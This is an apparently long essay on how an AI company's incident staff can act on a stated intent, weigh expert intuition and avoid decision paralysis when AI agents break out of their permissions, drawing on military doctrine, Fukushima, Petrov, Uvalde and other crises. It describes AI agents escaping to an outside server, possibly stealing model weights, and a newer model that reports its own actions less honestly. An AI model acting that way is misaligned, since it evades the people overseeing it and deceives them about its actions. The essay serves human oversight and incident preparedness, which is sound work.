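- **Disciplined initiative:** subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits, then act to achieve the intent and report what they did.
- **Risk acceptance:** commanders accept some risk because waiting for perfect information is also risky.

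The intent may include the purpose (the broader reason for the operation), the key tasks (what the force as a whole must do), and the end state (how things should stand when the operation is over). Commanders write the intent themselves, and soldiers two levels below them should be able to remember it. An intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long.

Subordinates who want to depart from their orders should first try to reach their commander, if time allows. If they can't, or if an opportunity is about to pass, they must act on their own judgement. When they are unsure whether to call or act, they should act, provided they stay within the commander's intent.

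Commanders still reserve some decisions for themselves and remain responsible for whatever their subordinates do. The U.S. Army also advises tighter control where the risk is high, the law is unclear, or people have had little training together.

### How often subordinates understand the intent

In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, tested whether subordinates act as their commanders intend. They used four active battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade's order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write his own order based on it, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then spent a week writing their orders and presented them to him.

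The commanders then considered two reports of events that had made the plan outdated. In one, a company could not complete its task but could still help achieve the battalion's purpose. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders explained what they would expect each company commander to do, and the company commanders explained what they would do.

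The battalion commanders judged the response to match their intent in 17 of the 32 cases, or 53%. But in three of those, the company commander had misread the situation and happened to choose the expected action. In three more, the battalion commander accepted a substantially different decision because the reasoning seemed broadly right. Counting those six as mismatches lowers the rate to 11 in 32, or 34%.

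The study was small, and its situations were meant to be difficult. It also measured agreement with the commander, who may have been wrong. Still, these officers had common training and had discussed the plan with their commander beforehand. The company commanders who matched the intent had gone back to the written statement, while the others had mostly ignored it. Some of the others waited for more information, and some kept to their original task after it had stopped mattering. A few disagreed with their commander about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay". Their time serving under him, from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference.

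Poor drafting may be part of the problem. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 statements of intent, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck describes a brigade commander who was proud of his long written statement, most of which told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify it, he gave his real priority in a couple of sentences.

### Why armies endorse mission command without practising it

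Subordinates also need permission to use their judgement, and many armies give it more readily on paper than in practice. The general then in charge of US Army training said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, a US military base in Virginia. The Army rewrote its manual in 2019 partly to close the gap between what it said and what it did. The old manual had added to the confusion by using "mission command" for a philosophy, a set of tasks and a technical system.

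New wording can't remove the other causes. Senior leaders told the base's reporter that mandatory training had left junior leaders with too few chances to lead. In 2002, Leonard Wong of the US Army War College found that company commanders had 297 days' worth of requirements to fit into the 256 days a year available for training. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) describes how a chief of staff can call for less micromanagement and win general approval while detailed orders keep arriving. War Room, the War College's online journal, blames a lack of trust and a bureaucracy that makes leaders avoid risk.

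Better communications make it easier for senior leaders to interfere. Grounded Curiosity's *Trusting Imperfection*, an Australian article, relays a War College teacher's recollection of four-star generals who wanted the radio frequency of a single platoon. DeLeon (2021), in *Eliminating Micromanagement and Embracing a Mission Command Culture*, also counts communications technology among the causes of micromanagement, along with rigid officer education. Most of this is the opinion of experienced people, and it doesn't show which cause matters most. But an AI company has the same temptations, since its chief executive can join any incident call from home at any hour.

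### Yoshida and the seawater at Fukushima

The best-known case of a manager acting against orders in a technological emergency comes from Japan. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and its reactors began to overheat. The next day the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, was running out of fresh water for reactor 1 and decided to pump in seawater. This timeline combines TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*, by the company that owned the plant, with the government inquiry's interim report, *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*:

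| Time on 12 March | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | Yoshida orders preparations for seawater, and TEPCO's president approves |
| 15:36 | An explosion damages the hoses |
| 17:55 | The economy minister orders TEPCO to fill the reactor with seawater |
| 19:04 | Pumping begins |
| About 19:25 | TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office reports that the office has not approved the pumping |
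| 20:20 | The prime minister has approved, and Yoshida announces that pumping will resume |

Prime Minister Naoto Kan had asked whether seawater could restart a nuclear chain reaction. TEPCO's liaison, Ichiro Takekuro, told the meeting that the decision could wait an hour or two, because he thought staff were still repairing the hoses. He then phoned Yoshida, learned that pumping had begun, and asked him to stop. TEPCO's head office agreed, believing it could not go ahead without the prime minister.

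Yoshida feared that if pumping stopped, nobody could say when it would start again. He called over the man in charge of the pumping and quietly told him to ignore the order that was coming. Then he ordered the stop loudly enough for the whole room to hear. Head office and most of his own staff believed the order was real.

The case shows how a clear purpose can help when instructions conflict. Everyone involved wanted to keep the reactor from getting worse, and the minister had formally ordered the use of seawater. Takekuro made his request from a room where people didn't know the pumps were running. Yoshida had better information than the people instructing him, as the Prussian reformers would have expected. If TEPCO and the government had agreed beforehand that the plant manager decided how to cool the reactors, Yoshida could have refused the request openly.

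It also shows that someone needs to be responsible for carrying out a stated purpose. At 17:12 on the first evening, Yoshida told his staff to consider using fire engines to cool the reactors. None of the emergency centre's 12 teams regarded this as its job, and nobody seriously took it up until about 02:00. The inquiry considers this one reason cooling started so late.

But the case doesn't show that Yoshida's disobedience saved the reactor. The Japan Times' *Water from fire trucks didn't reach Fukushima No. 1 reactor cores* (2013) reports that TEPCO later found some of the water had gone into pipes that didn't lead to the cores. Obeying would have interrupted the pumping for less than an hour. One famous success is also not enough to infer how often people on the spot are right. The inquiry's final report, *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, describes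 disputes over two other reactors in which Yoshida and head office gave way to the prime minister's office.

Yoshida's conduct doesn't fit mission command either. He could reach his superiors, and they had told him to stop. The Army's manual requires subordinates to report when they depart from their orders, but he hid what he was doing. If Kan's worry had been justified, the people responsible for protecting the public would have thought the pumps were off. The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) reported that some people criticised him for acting alone, while others thought he had kept the crisis from getting worse.

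An AI company should be especially wary of copying him. A launch manager who was sure an alert was false could secretly keep the agents running and feel just as justified. Employees should therefore be free to stop agents against a manager's wishes, but never to keep them running in secret after an order to stop.

### Can engineers work like this?

The on-call engineer at 02:10 has much in common with a company commander. She sees the logs first, the plan may not fit what she sees, and the people who could give her orders are asleep. Security staff who find a stolen password in use are in the same position.

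AI companies differ greatly from militaries, though. Officers spend years learning the same doctrine and exercising together, and they still often misread their commander's intent. An engineer at an AI company may have joined last month from a company where "contain" meant something else, and she may never have met the head of safety or worked through an incident with them. Nobody appears to have tested mission command at an AI company. In OpenAI's September incident, staff had a written rule about pausing and were still unsure what to do.

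Mistakes with advanced AI may also be harder to recover from. Under the manual, commanders should tolerate honest mistakes in training so that soldiers learn before combat, but an engineer who restarts the wrong system can release an AI agent that nobody can bring back under control.

Governments usually avoid delegating the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order their use. Many of the weapons have coded locks, and two officers must act together to launch a missile. Governments accept that this may be slow because one mistaken use could kill millions of people. But they have also had to plan for losing contact with their leaders. President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling the commanders of missile submarines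 what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

Firing a nuclear weapon requires central authorization, but either of the two officers can hold back without a code. For an AI company, restarting or releasing a dangerous model is like firing, and stopping it is like holding back. The nuclear model therefore supports leaving restarts and releases to top leadership, but it gives little support for making the engineer wait for permission to stop a model.

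The costs support the same conclusion. Suppose the engineer understood the company's intent no better than the officers in the study, and the head of safety would have opposed 66 of her 100 four-hour stops. At $500,000 each, those 66 stops would cost $33 million, far less than the $2 billion theft that a single mistaken restart could allow.

This mixed design has weaknesses. Stopping is not always safe. At Fukushima, the protective step was to keep the pumps running. The engineer may also think of measures other than stopping or restarting, such as wiping a compromised machine, which could destroy evidence, or breaking into the outside server to delete what the agents left there, which could be a crime. The statement therefore has to set limits as well as a purpose.

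Senior people may also take back decisions they have formally delegated. An article from the U.S. Army Special Warfare Center and School suggests that a superior may step in after making sure that everyone understood the original instructions, or when critical new information arrives. The company could apply this to the head of safety, who may want to change the engineer's containment measures, and to the chief executive, who should listen and keep quiet if merely uneasy.

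### An 84-word statement

The head of safety should write the statement personally, without a committee. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* recommends saying what people must do and why, and ranking priorities strictly, because two equal priorities leave the reader to guess which one matters more. The invented company's statement could read:

> Keep our AI agents from doing harm we cannot undo. Protecting other people comes before protecting this company. If agents may be acting outside their permissions, stop them and then find out why. You do not need permission to stop or disconnect anything the company owns. Tell the head of safety as you act, and save the logs. Do not touch other people's systems, delete a model or restart anything. We have succeeded when every agent is under our control and the evidence is intact.

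The first sentence gives the purpose, the middle sentences give the key tasks and limits, and the last gives the end state. The statement doesn't mention Tuesday's release, so nobody can weigh the release against stopping.

Suppose the command to stop the agents fails at 02:20, and the engineer can cut them off only by disconnecting a data centre that also runs the company's public chatbot. Neither the head of safety nor either deputy has answered. The decision table doesn't mention this option, but the engineer can use the statement of intent to decide. The company owns the data centre and can recover from a few hours without a chatbot, so she disconnects it.

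Suppose instead that the command works, but one agent is halfway through updating the control software of a customer's water-treatment plant. Interrupting the update could leave a town without clean water. The second sentence of the statement is a reason to stop the agent at once, but the first is a reason to let it finish. The engineer can stop all the other agents and keep calling about this one until the automatic stop at 03:00. If nobody answers, the statement doesn't settle what she should do. The company could have avoided this problem by listing the jobs that are dangerous to interrupt, with a safe way to end each.

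Shattuck turned his experiment into a training exercise that would help find such gaps. Somebody other than the head of safety writes three to five incidents in which the normal plan fails but the purpose still makes sense. The head of safety explains on video what the engineer should do in each. The engineers then record their own answers without seeing the video, and everyone watches the recordings together. They should compare reasons as well as actions, because an engineer who guessed right in the exercise may guess wrong in a real incident.

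## Judge how far to trust experienced people's intuition

With a statement of intent, the on-call engineer knows what the company wants, but she still has to judge what is happening. At 02:10 she will probably have a hunch before she does any analysis. How far her colleagues should trust that hunch depends on how she formed it.

### How fire commanders decide

Textbook decision-making means listing several options and comparing them. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied whether people do this when they have seconds to choose (*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army). They interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked what the officer had noticed at each decision, what else the officer could have done, and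 why they hadn't done it.

The 32 incidents contained 156 such choices, and the officers made nearly four-fifths of them in under a minute. They compared options in only 18 cases and had to invent a new course of action in 11. In the other 127 (81%), they recognised the situation and knew what to do. Many officers did not feel they had made a decision.

Klein and colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision, a choice made by recognising a situation as familiar and mentally testing the first workable action. It works like this:

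1. **Recognise the situation.** Cues such as the colour of the smoke match a type of fire the commander knows.
2. **Recall what goes with it.** The match brings to mind a goal, an expectation of what will happen next, and a usual response.
3. **Imagine carrying out the response.** The commander looks for anything that would go wrong.
4. **Act, adjust or move on.** If the response seems to work, the commander orders it. If not, the commander changes it or tries the next one.

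In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign at a highway overpass. The commander imagined fitting the standard harness but rejected it because turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons. Then he thought of the belts that attach firefighters to their ladders, which fasten from behind, and ordered one. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised afterwards that a rope would have been simpler. The method quickly finds an action that looks workable, but that action may not be the best one.

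Experienced people can also notice when a situation does not fit the patterns they know. Another officer sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of a house fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not go together as usual.

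Recognition was less useful in an oil pumping-station fire that took a week to contain and was unlike anything the local crews had fought. It accounted for only 10 of 22 choices there, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. Advanced AI will produce some emergencies that are just as unfamiliar to the people handling them.

### Checking the interviews

People asked about a past decision may misremember it or make it sound more orderly than it was, and four of the incidents were more than five years old. The researchers often had to infer what the alternatives had been, and they did not formally check whether different people would classify the answers the same way. They did not study whether the decisions were correct.

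In *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) relied less on memory. They fitted 23 British incident commanders with head-mounted cameras, recorded 33 incidents, and showed each commander the footage within 24 hours. After assessing a situation, the commanders usually acted without first forming an explicit plan, which supports the recognition step. But the researchers found little sign that commanders thought ahead about the consequences, so the evidence for the mental test is weaker.

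Experts and computers can score every chess move, so researchers can directly check the quality of players' intuitive choices. In a 2022 study of 34 players, many of them very strong, Medvegy and colleagues found that the first move a player thought of tended to be better than the second or third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 mostly weaker players and found that their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones. Both studies used only four positions, but they suggest that a person needs considerable skill before their first idea deserves special weight.

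### When intuition deserves trust

Klein spent much of his career studying experts' successes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his studying their mistakes. They expected to disagree when they compared notes, but Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), reached a shared answer. Intuition can be trusted when two conditions hold:

- The environment gives reliable cues to what is happening or will happen next.
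- The person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in intensive care for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and listed the cues they had used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future movements.

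Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor whose predictions about which patients would develop typhoid came true because he infected them himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between.

Confidence is a poor guide because it depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, even if there is little of it. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. The head of safety should therefore ask the engineer how many such cases she has seen and how she found out whether she was right, rather than how sure she is.

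### Tetlock's political experts

Experts in a subject are not always good at predicting it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on nearly 20 years of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts did no better at long-term forecasts than attentive newspaper readers. Those who drew on many ideas did somewhat better than those who explained everything with one theory. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting was impossible.

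Later work suggests that this was too strong. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers ran a team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. Thousands of volunteers answered precise questions, most of which resolved within a year, and were scored on each. The best 2% in one year generally stayed ahead in the next, and a short course in probability improved accuracy. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published an analysis of forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not changes to borders.

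So people can learn to forecast some political events, at least when the questions are clear and the answers arrive soon. But none of this research tested whether anyone can predict how a particular government will react overnight to an intrusion by another country's AI agents. A China specialist on the call can usefully explain who in Beijing would receive the news, but colleagues should give little weight to the specialist's hunch about how that person will respond.

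### Petrov and the USS Vincennes

Early on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings. In later interviews, he explained that a first strike would hardly consist of only five missiles, that the system was new and he did not trust it, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also put his chances of being right at about 50–50.

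On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from an airport used by both airliners and fighters. The crew identified it as an F-14 fighter and reported it was descending towards them. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain had it shot down. It was an Iran Air passenger flight, and all 290 people on board died. The ship's recordings showed the plane had been climbing. The Navy's investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack might have led the crew to distort what they saw.

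The disaster prompted the Navy to fund research on decisions under stress. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* reports interviews with 31 experienced personnel who worked with the same combat system the Vincennes had. They chose 95% of their courses of action by recognition, so this is how naval crews normally decide, whether the result is good or bad.

Petrov's judgement only partly met the conditions for trustworthy intuition. He was an engineer who knew the warning system well, so he had good reason to doubt it. But nobody had ever seen a nuclear first strike, so his belief about how large one would be came from theory. The crew of the Vincennes had trained for air attacks but had little practice at telling an airliner from an attacker during a real battle.

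The Petrov and Vincennes cases don't show whether officers should trust their instincts. People remember both cases because of how they ended, and one outcome is weak evidence of skill. Suppose an officer is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a guesser who is right half the time. One correct call raises the probability that the officer is an expert only from 50% to 64%. Nine correct calls out of ten would raise it to about 98%.

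A long record of correct judgments can mislead if the danger is rare. An officer who dismissed every missile warning would have been right every time until a real attack. In the invented company, where one alert in 100 is real, an engineer who dismissed them all would be right 99% of the time but miss every real danger. The company should therefore count the real dangers she catches separately from her false alarms, and run drills so that there are enough cases to count.

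### Which AI judgements offer feedback

An AI crisis calls for many kinds of judgement, and the same person may be skilled at only some of them:

| Judgement | Reliable cues? | Feedback? | Weight to give a hunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to contain a familiar kind of intrusion | Yes | Within hours, and from drills | High |
| Whether a familiar system's logs look normal | Yes | Quick, if someone investigates | High |
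| Whether an alert is false | Some | Only if someone checks dismissed alerts | Moderate |
| Whether a new model will behave in use as it did in tests | Few | Weeks or months later | Low |
| What a new model is trying to do | Few, and the model may hide them | Rarely conclusive | Very low |
| How a rival government will react | Few | Late and ambiguous | Very low |

Kahneman and Klein consider such uneven skill normal. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud. The danger is that a person's success at one task makes others trust their views on another. A head of security who has contained fifty intrusions will sound convincing when explaining why the agents broke out, but may never have learned whether any such explanation was correct.

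The third row can easily produce misleading feedback. If staff close an alert as false and nobody checks it again, they will remember the decision as correct. The OpenAI reviewers who took failed requests as a sign that an agent had not got out would have had no reason to change their minds without a later investigation. A company can correct for this by having someone reopen a random sample of closed alerts each week.

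### Have the incidents of 2026 built experience?

Staff at AI companies have now dealt with several real escapes. They have also had some good practice, because the break-out tests during OpenAI's autumn pause gave engineers quick, clear feedback on their defences.

But this is little experience compared with an average of 23 years of firefighting. Few people have handled more than one serious incident, and most of them work at one of two companies. Feedback on real escapes has also been slow. OpenAI discovered some intrusions only weeks later, and by then the staff on duty may have forgotten what they noticed.

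New models make some of this experience obsolete. Knowledge of networks, stolen passwords and shutdown procedures should stay useful because these change slowly, but what people know about a model's behavior may hold only until the next release. Experience with an old model can be worse than none if it makes people confident about the new one. For example, an engineer who had learned to believe GPT-6 Astra's reports of its own actions would have trusted the less honest GPT-6.1 Astra too much.

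The research on nurses suggests a way to preserve the useful parts of experienced people's intuition. A company could interview the people who handled each incident, ask what they noticed at each moment, and turn the answers into a list of cues for new staff. Before each release, someone should test which cues still work on the new model and delete the rest.

### Three checks for a short window

Some checks take only a few minutes. The Hippocratic Post's *GoPro cameras improve firefighting decisions* describes Decision Controls, a rapid mental checklist for incident commanders. Once commanders have an action in mind, they ask what goal it serves, what they expect to happen, and whether the benefit justifies the risk. Wildfire Today reports that researchers evaluated 48 British commanders after an hour of training, and those who had learned the checklist were more likely to form explicit plans.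 The study measured how commanders decided, and better planning may not always lead to better results. The method has since entered Britain's national guidance, according to Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services*.

For an AI company, three checks would cover most of the same ground:

- **State the cue.** The person says what they noticed, so that others can verify it.
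- **Say what would contradict it.** They name a fact that would change their mind and look for it.
- **Score separate factors before judging the whole.** They rate each factor on its own evidence, before hearing colleagues' opinions.

The scoring has the most evidence behind it. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in only eight, largely because they treat similar cases the same way. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes redesigning the army interviews so that interviewers scored six traits separately before giving an overall impression. Both the scores and the final impression predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. An AI company has too few past incidents to build a tested formula,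 but scoring at least stops one striking fact from influencing how people judge all the others.

These checks should apply mainly to hunches that something is safe. If the logs look wrong to the on-call engineer, she should stop the agents at once, even if, like the officer in the hot, quiet house, she can't explain why. A four-hour false stop costs the company at most $500,000.

Now suppose she thinks the outside server is just a mislabelled test machine. She has dealt with twenty similar alerts, all harmless. That record sounds reassuring, but if one alert in 100 is real, there is an 82% chance that twenty in a row will be harmless, whatever her skill. So she takes three minutes to fill in a card, scoring each factor from 0 (reassuring) to 2 (worrying):

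| Question | Her answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What cue am I relying on? | The server's name looks like one of the test team's | – |
| What would contradict it? | The server is missing from the company's inventory | – |
| Who owns the server? | It is not in the inventory | 2 |
| How much data has left? | Very little so far | 0 |
| How did the agents get access? | Unclear | 1 |
| Have I seen this with the current model? | No, all twenty alerts involved the old one | 2 |

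The company requires a shutdown if any score is 2, so she orders one at 02:13 and the agents are off by 02:53. If every score had been 0, she would have sent the card to the head of safety, who could have checked her explanation before cancelling the automatic stop at 03:00.

Later that morning, someone will probably ask her whether the agents were trying to steal the model's weights. She can report what they connected to and what they sent, but her experience gives her no special insight into their aims, and she should say so. When the investigation ends, the security team should write the cause on her card and return it, so that she learns whether the server's name was a useful cue.

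## Prevent paralysis and diffused responsibility

An engineer working alone can fill in a card and order a shutdown in three minutes, but the same decision can take much longer with six people on a call. Each person raises another concern, and any of them may assume that someone else is in charge.

### Deliberating without deciding

Decision inertia means continuing to deliberate without committing to a choice when every option looks bad. Power and Alison studied it in *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences* by interviewing 31 British commanders (15 from fire services, 12 from the police and four from ambulance services) with an average of 24 years' service. Each described a difficult, high-stakes decision that would have been very hard to reverse, in incidents such as riots, hostage-taking, gas leaks and collapsed buildings.

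The commanders wanted to save lives, which usually meant acting, and to avoid making things worse, which often meant holding back. They imagined injured colleagues if they acted and a growing incident if they waited, so they went back over the situation and the options instead of choosing. Some of their fears had little to do with public safety, such as professional embarrassment, bad publicity and lawyers spending years scrutinizing one decision.

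The commanders had volunteered for the study and were recalling past events, and the researchers deliberately did not count how many raised each problem, so the study can't show how common inertia is. Many commanders also described overcoming it, thanks to experience and a sense that deciding was their job. One said, "I've never been to an incident where I felt I've had enough information".

People suffering from decision inertia are working hard on the problem, unlike people who have put a decision aside or have a good reason to wait. Power and Alison (2019), in *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, call deliberation redundant when no more useful information is coming and it continues until the chance to act has gone. In Lancaster University's *Why dithering politicians are like donkeys*, Power describes a choice between bad and worse in which "the option of doing nothing is worst of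 all".

A team with a good reason to wait can name the fact it needs, who will supply it and when. For example, the head of safety might investigate by giving the network team ten minutes to find out who owns the outside server. Continuing to ask after the network team reports that it can't find out is inertia rather than investigation.

### A simulated air crash with 14 agencies

Groups can stall too. *Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) reports this in a two-day exercise with 194 participants from 14 agencies. In the scenario, two aircraft crashed over a city, one into a residential tower and the other a power station. Each agency's support staff worked in a separate room and sent messages through a control room, while senior commanders sat together. On average, an agency sent 56 messages seeking information, 30 about decisions and 16 about actions.

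Five outside experts picked six decisions for which the agencies needed to talk to each other:

| Decision | Deadline? | More than two agencies? | Clear direction from the top? | Share of messages between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate crews and equipment | No | Yes | No | 19% |
| Sort and recover casualties | No | Yes | No | 42% |
| Deal with failed communications | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
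| Choose a reception centre | No | No | Yes | 59% |
| Evacuate people from toxic smoke | Yes | Yes | No | 60% |
| Hand over to the local authority | No | No | Yes | 78% |

For the first two decisions, agencies mostly asked their own people for more facts and failed to coordinate at the scene. The reception centre and the handover went much better, although neither had a deadline. In both cases, senior commanders had stated a goal and put the local authority in charge. The evacuation had a deadline but no clear goal, and the agencies talked to each other but did not focus on acting.

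This suggests that a named lead and a clear goal may help more than a deadline. But the two successes also involved only two agencies, which may have made them easier. Across the six decisions, the link between these obstacles and poor contact was not statistically significant, and Alison and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. The messaging system may also have encouraged people to ask questions.

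### How threat changes an organisation

The agencies' retreat into their own affairs fits the older theory of threat rigidity. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations under threat. They proposed that people in danger take in less information and rely more on what they already believe, while control moves to fewer people at the top. The organisation then repeats its usual response more firmly, which helps if the danger is familiar but is harmful if the situation has changed.

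At an AI company, this could mean that the chief executive takes over the decision and everyone reports to them, even though they know the least about the logs. The theory draws together many earlier findings but is not itself a test. It also doesn't describe every crisis, since in some, control never reaches the top because nobody takes it.

### Uvalde: a commander who did not take command

On 24 May 2022 a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. He entered the school at 11:33. Police officers were inside by 11:36, but retreated when he shot at them. From 12:03, a child in one of the classrooms was calling the emergency number, and officers heard more shots at 12:21. They went in and killed him at 12:50, 77 minutes after he had entered.

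A committee of the Texas House of Representatives counted 376 officers at the scene of the Uvalde school shooting in its *Interim Report* (2022). The school district's written plan put its police chief in command, but he told the committee he had not thought of himself as the commander. He had left his radios behind and said he didn't know about the calls from children. He treated the gunman as barricaded in alone, which would have left time to wait, and looked for a key to a door that was probably unlocked. No other senior officer took over or made sure the chief was in charge.

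The company in the invented incident could fail in the same way, because people may not act on its list of decision owners. So the owner should have to say "I have the decision" when they join the call. If nobody has said it within two minutes, the next person on the list should say it.

### Manchester Arena: information with one overloaded officer

A suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena at 22:31 on 22 May 2017. At 22:47 the police duty officer declared Operation Plato, the plan for responding to a roaming gunman, but didn't tell the fire and ambulance services. The fire service's liaison officer couldn't reach the duty officer by phone and, fearing that a gunman might be at large, sent crews to a fire station about three miles from the arena. The first fire crews reached the arena at 00:37, two hours and six minutes after the explosion.

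The Manchester Arena Inquiry's second volume, *Emergency Response* (2022), found that the duty officer had far more tasks than one person could manage. He was the decision owner and was working at his post, but he had no time to pass on information that others needed. The inquiry concluded that one victim would probably have survived with better care.

A decision owner should therefore have very few other duties. At the invented company, the head of safety should decide, one deputy should handle calls to the government and the server's owner, and the other deputy should keep everyone informed.

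### Deepwater Horizon: permission from an absent manager

At about 21:49 on 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew could still try an emergency disconnect, which was meant to seal the well and free the rig. But the rig had two leaders. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain when it was under way or in an emergency.

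US Coast Guard investigators found in 2011 that during the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed eleven people, authority did not pass to the captain at once, and he asked the manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well. The manager was in the shower when the explosion happened and had to make his way to the bridge. A crew member activated the disconnect at about 21:56, but it failed.

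A faster decision might have made no difference, because the explosion had probably already damaged the control cables. The best time to disconnect was in the several minutes before the explosion, when drilling mud was coming up onto the rig. The rule for transferring command depended on recognising an emergency, but it didn't require anyone to announce one. A trigger the crew could see, such as mud on the deck, would have been harder to miss.

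### COVID-19: seven days in March

Governments can stall over days as well as minutes. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March 2020 that Britain had several times more cases than previously thought and that hospitals could be overwhelmed. The government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025 the inquiry judged that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that imposing restrictions sooner might have shortened it or made it unnecessary.

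Testing was too limited to show how far the virus had spread, while the health department gave misleading assurances and scientific advisers worked without clearly stated objectives from the government. Hallett (2025) adds in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that the routes for advice were confused. Scotland's chief scientist for health played no part in the response until March 2020 and was sometimes unsure where he fitted in. For a time that spring, the UK government's chief scientific adviser found it unclear how advice was reaching new groups of ministers.

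The inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the inquiry's claim that modelling had "established" this number, since all such models are uncertain. It also pointed out that the model moved the voluntary restrictions a week earlier too, so the 23,000 is not the effect of the lockdown alone. The regulator did not dispute the inquiry's conclusions. Replying for the inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah conceded that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding on timing.

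An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) makes a more basic objection, citing work by the statistician Simon Wood indicating that infections in England were already falling before the lockdown began. If he is right, the voluntary restrictions may have caused much of the decline, and introducing them a week earlier would probably still have saved lives. His finding casts more doubt on the need for the compulsory lockdown than on the need to act sooner.

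The UK's four governments faced the same virus in autumn 2020, which allows a rough comparison of how quickly they acted. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. The inquiry found that quick, strict local measures in Scotland slowed the rise in cases and avoided a nationwide lockdown. The four nations also differed in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

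### What hindsight adds

Members of an inquiry know how events ended when they judge people who had to act without that knowledge. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Members of an inquiry can likewise see a warning as clearer than it looked at the time.

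Inquiries study delays that ended badly. If a commander waits and the danger passes, nobody investigates, so inquiries can't show how often waiting is wrong. They are better evidence of faults that were visible at the time, such as an unanswered phone or a commander without a radio.

### Do the remedies work?

The best evidence supports putting one person clearly in charge. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students overhear what seemed to be a fellow student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. Later research found that this effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies.

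Training people to lead can also speed up a response. Hunziker and colleagues (2010), in *Brief Leadership Instructions Improve Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, randomly assigned 237 medical students to short instruction in either leadership or technique. Four months later, the teams taught leadership started resuscitating a dummy sooner. However, the response to an AI incident may be less well rehearsed than resuscitation.

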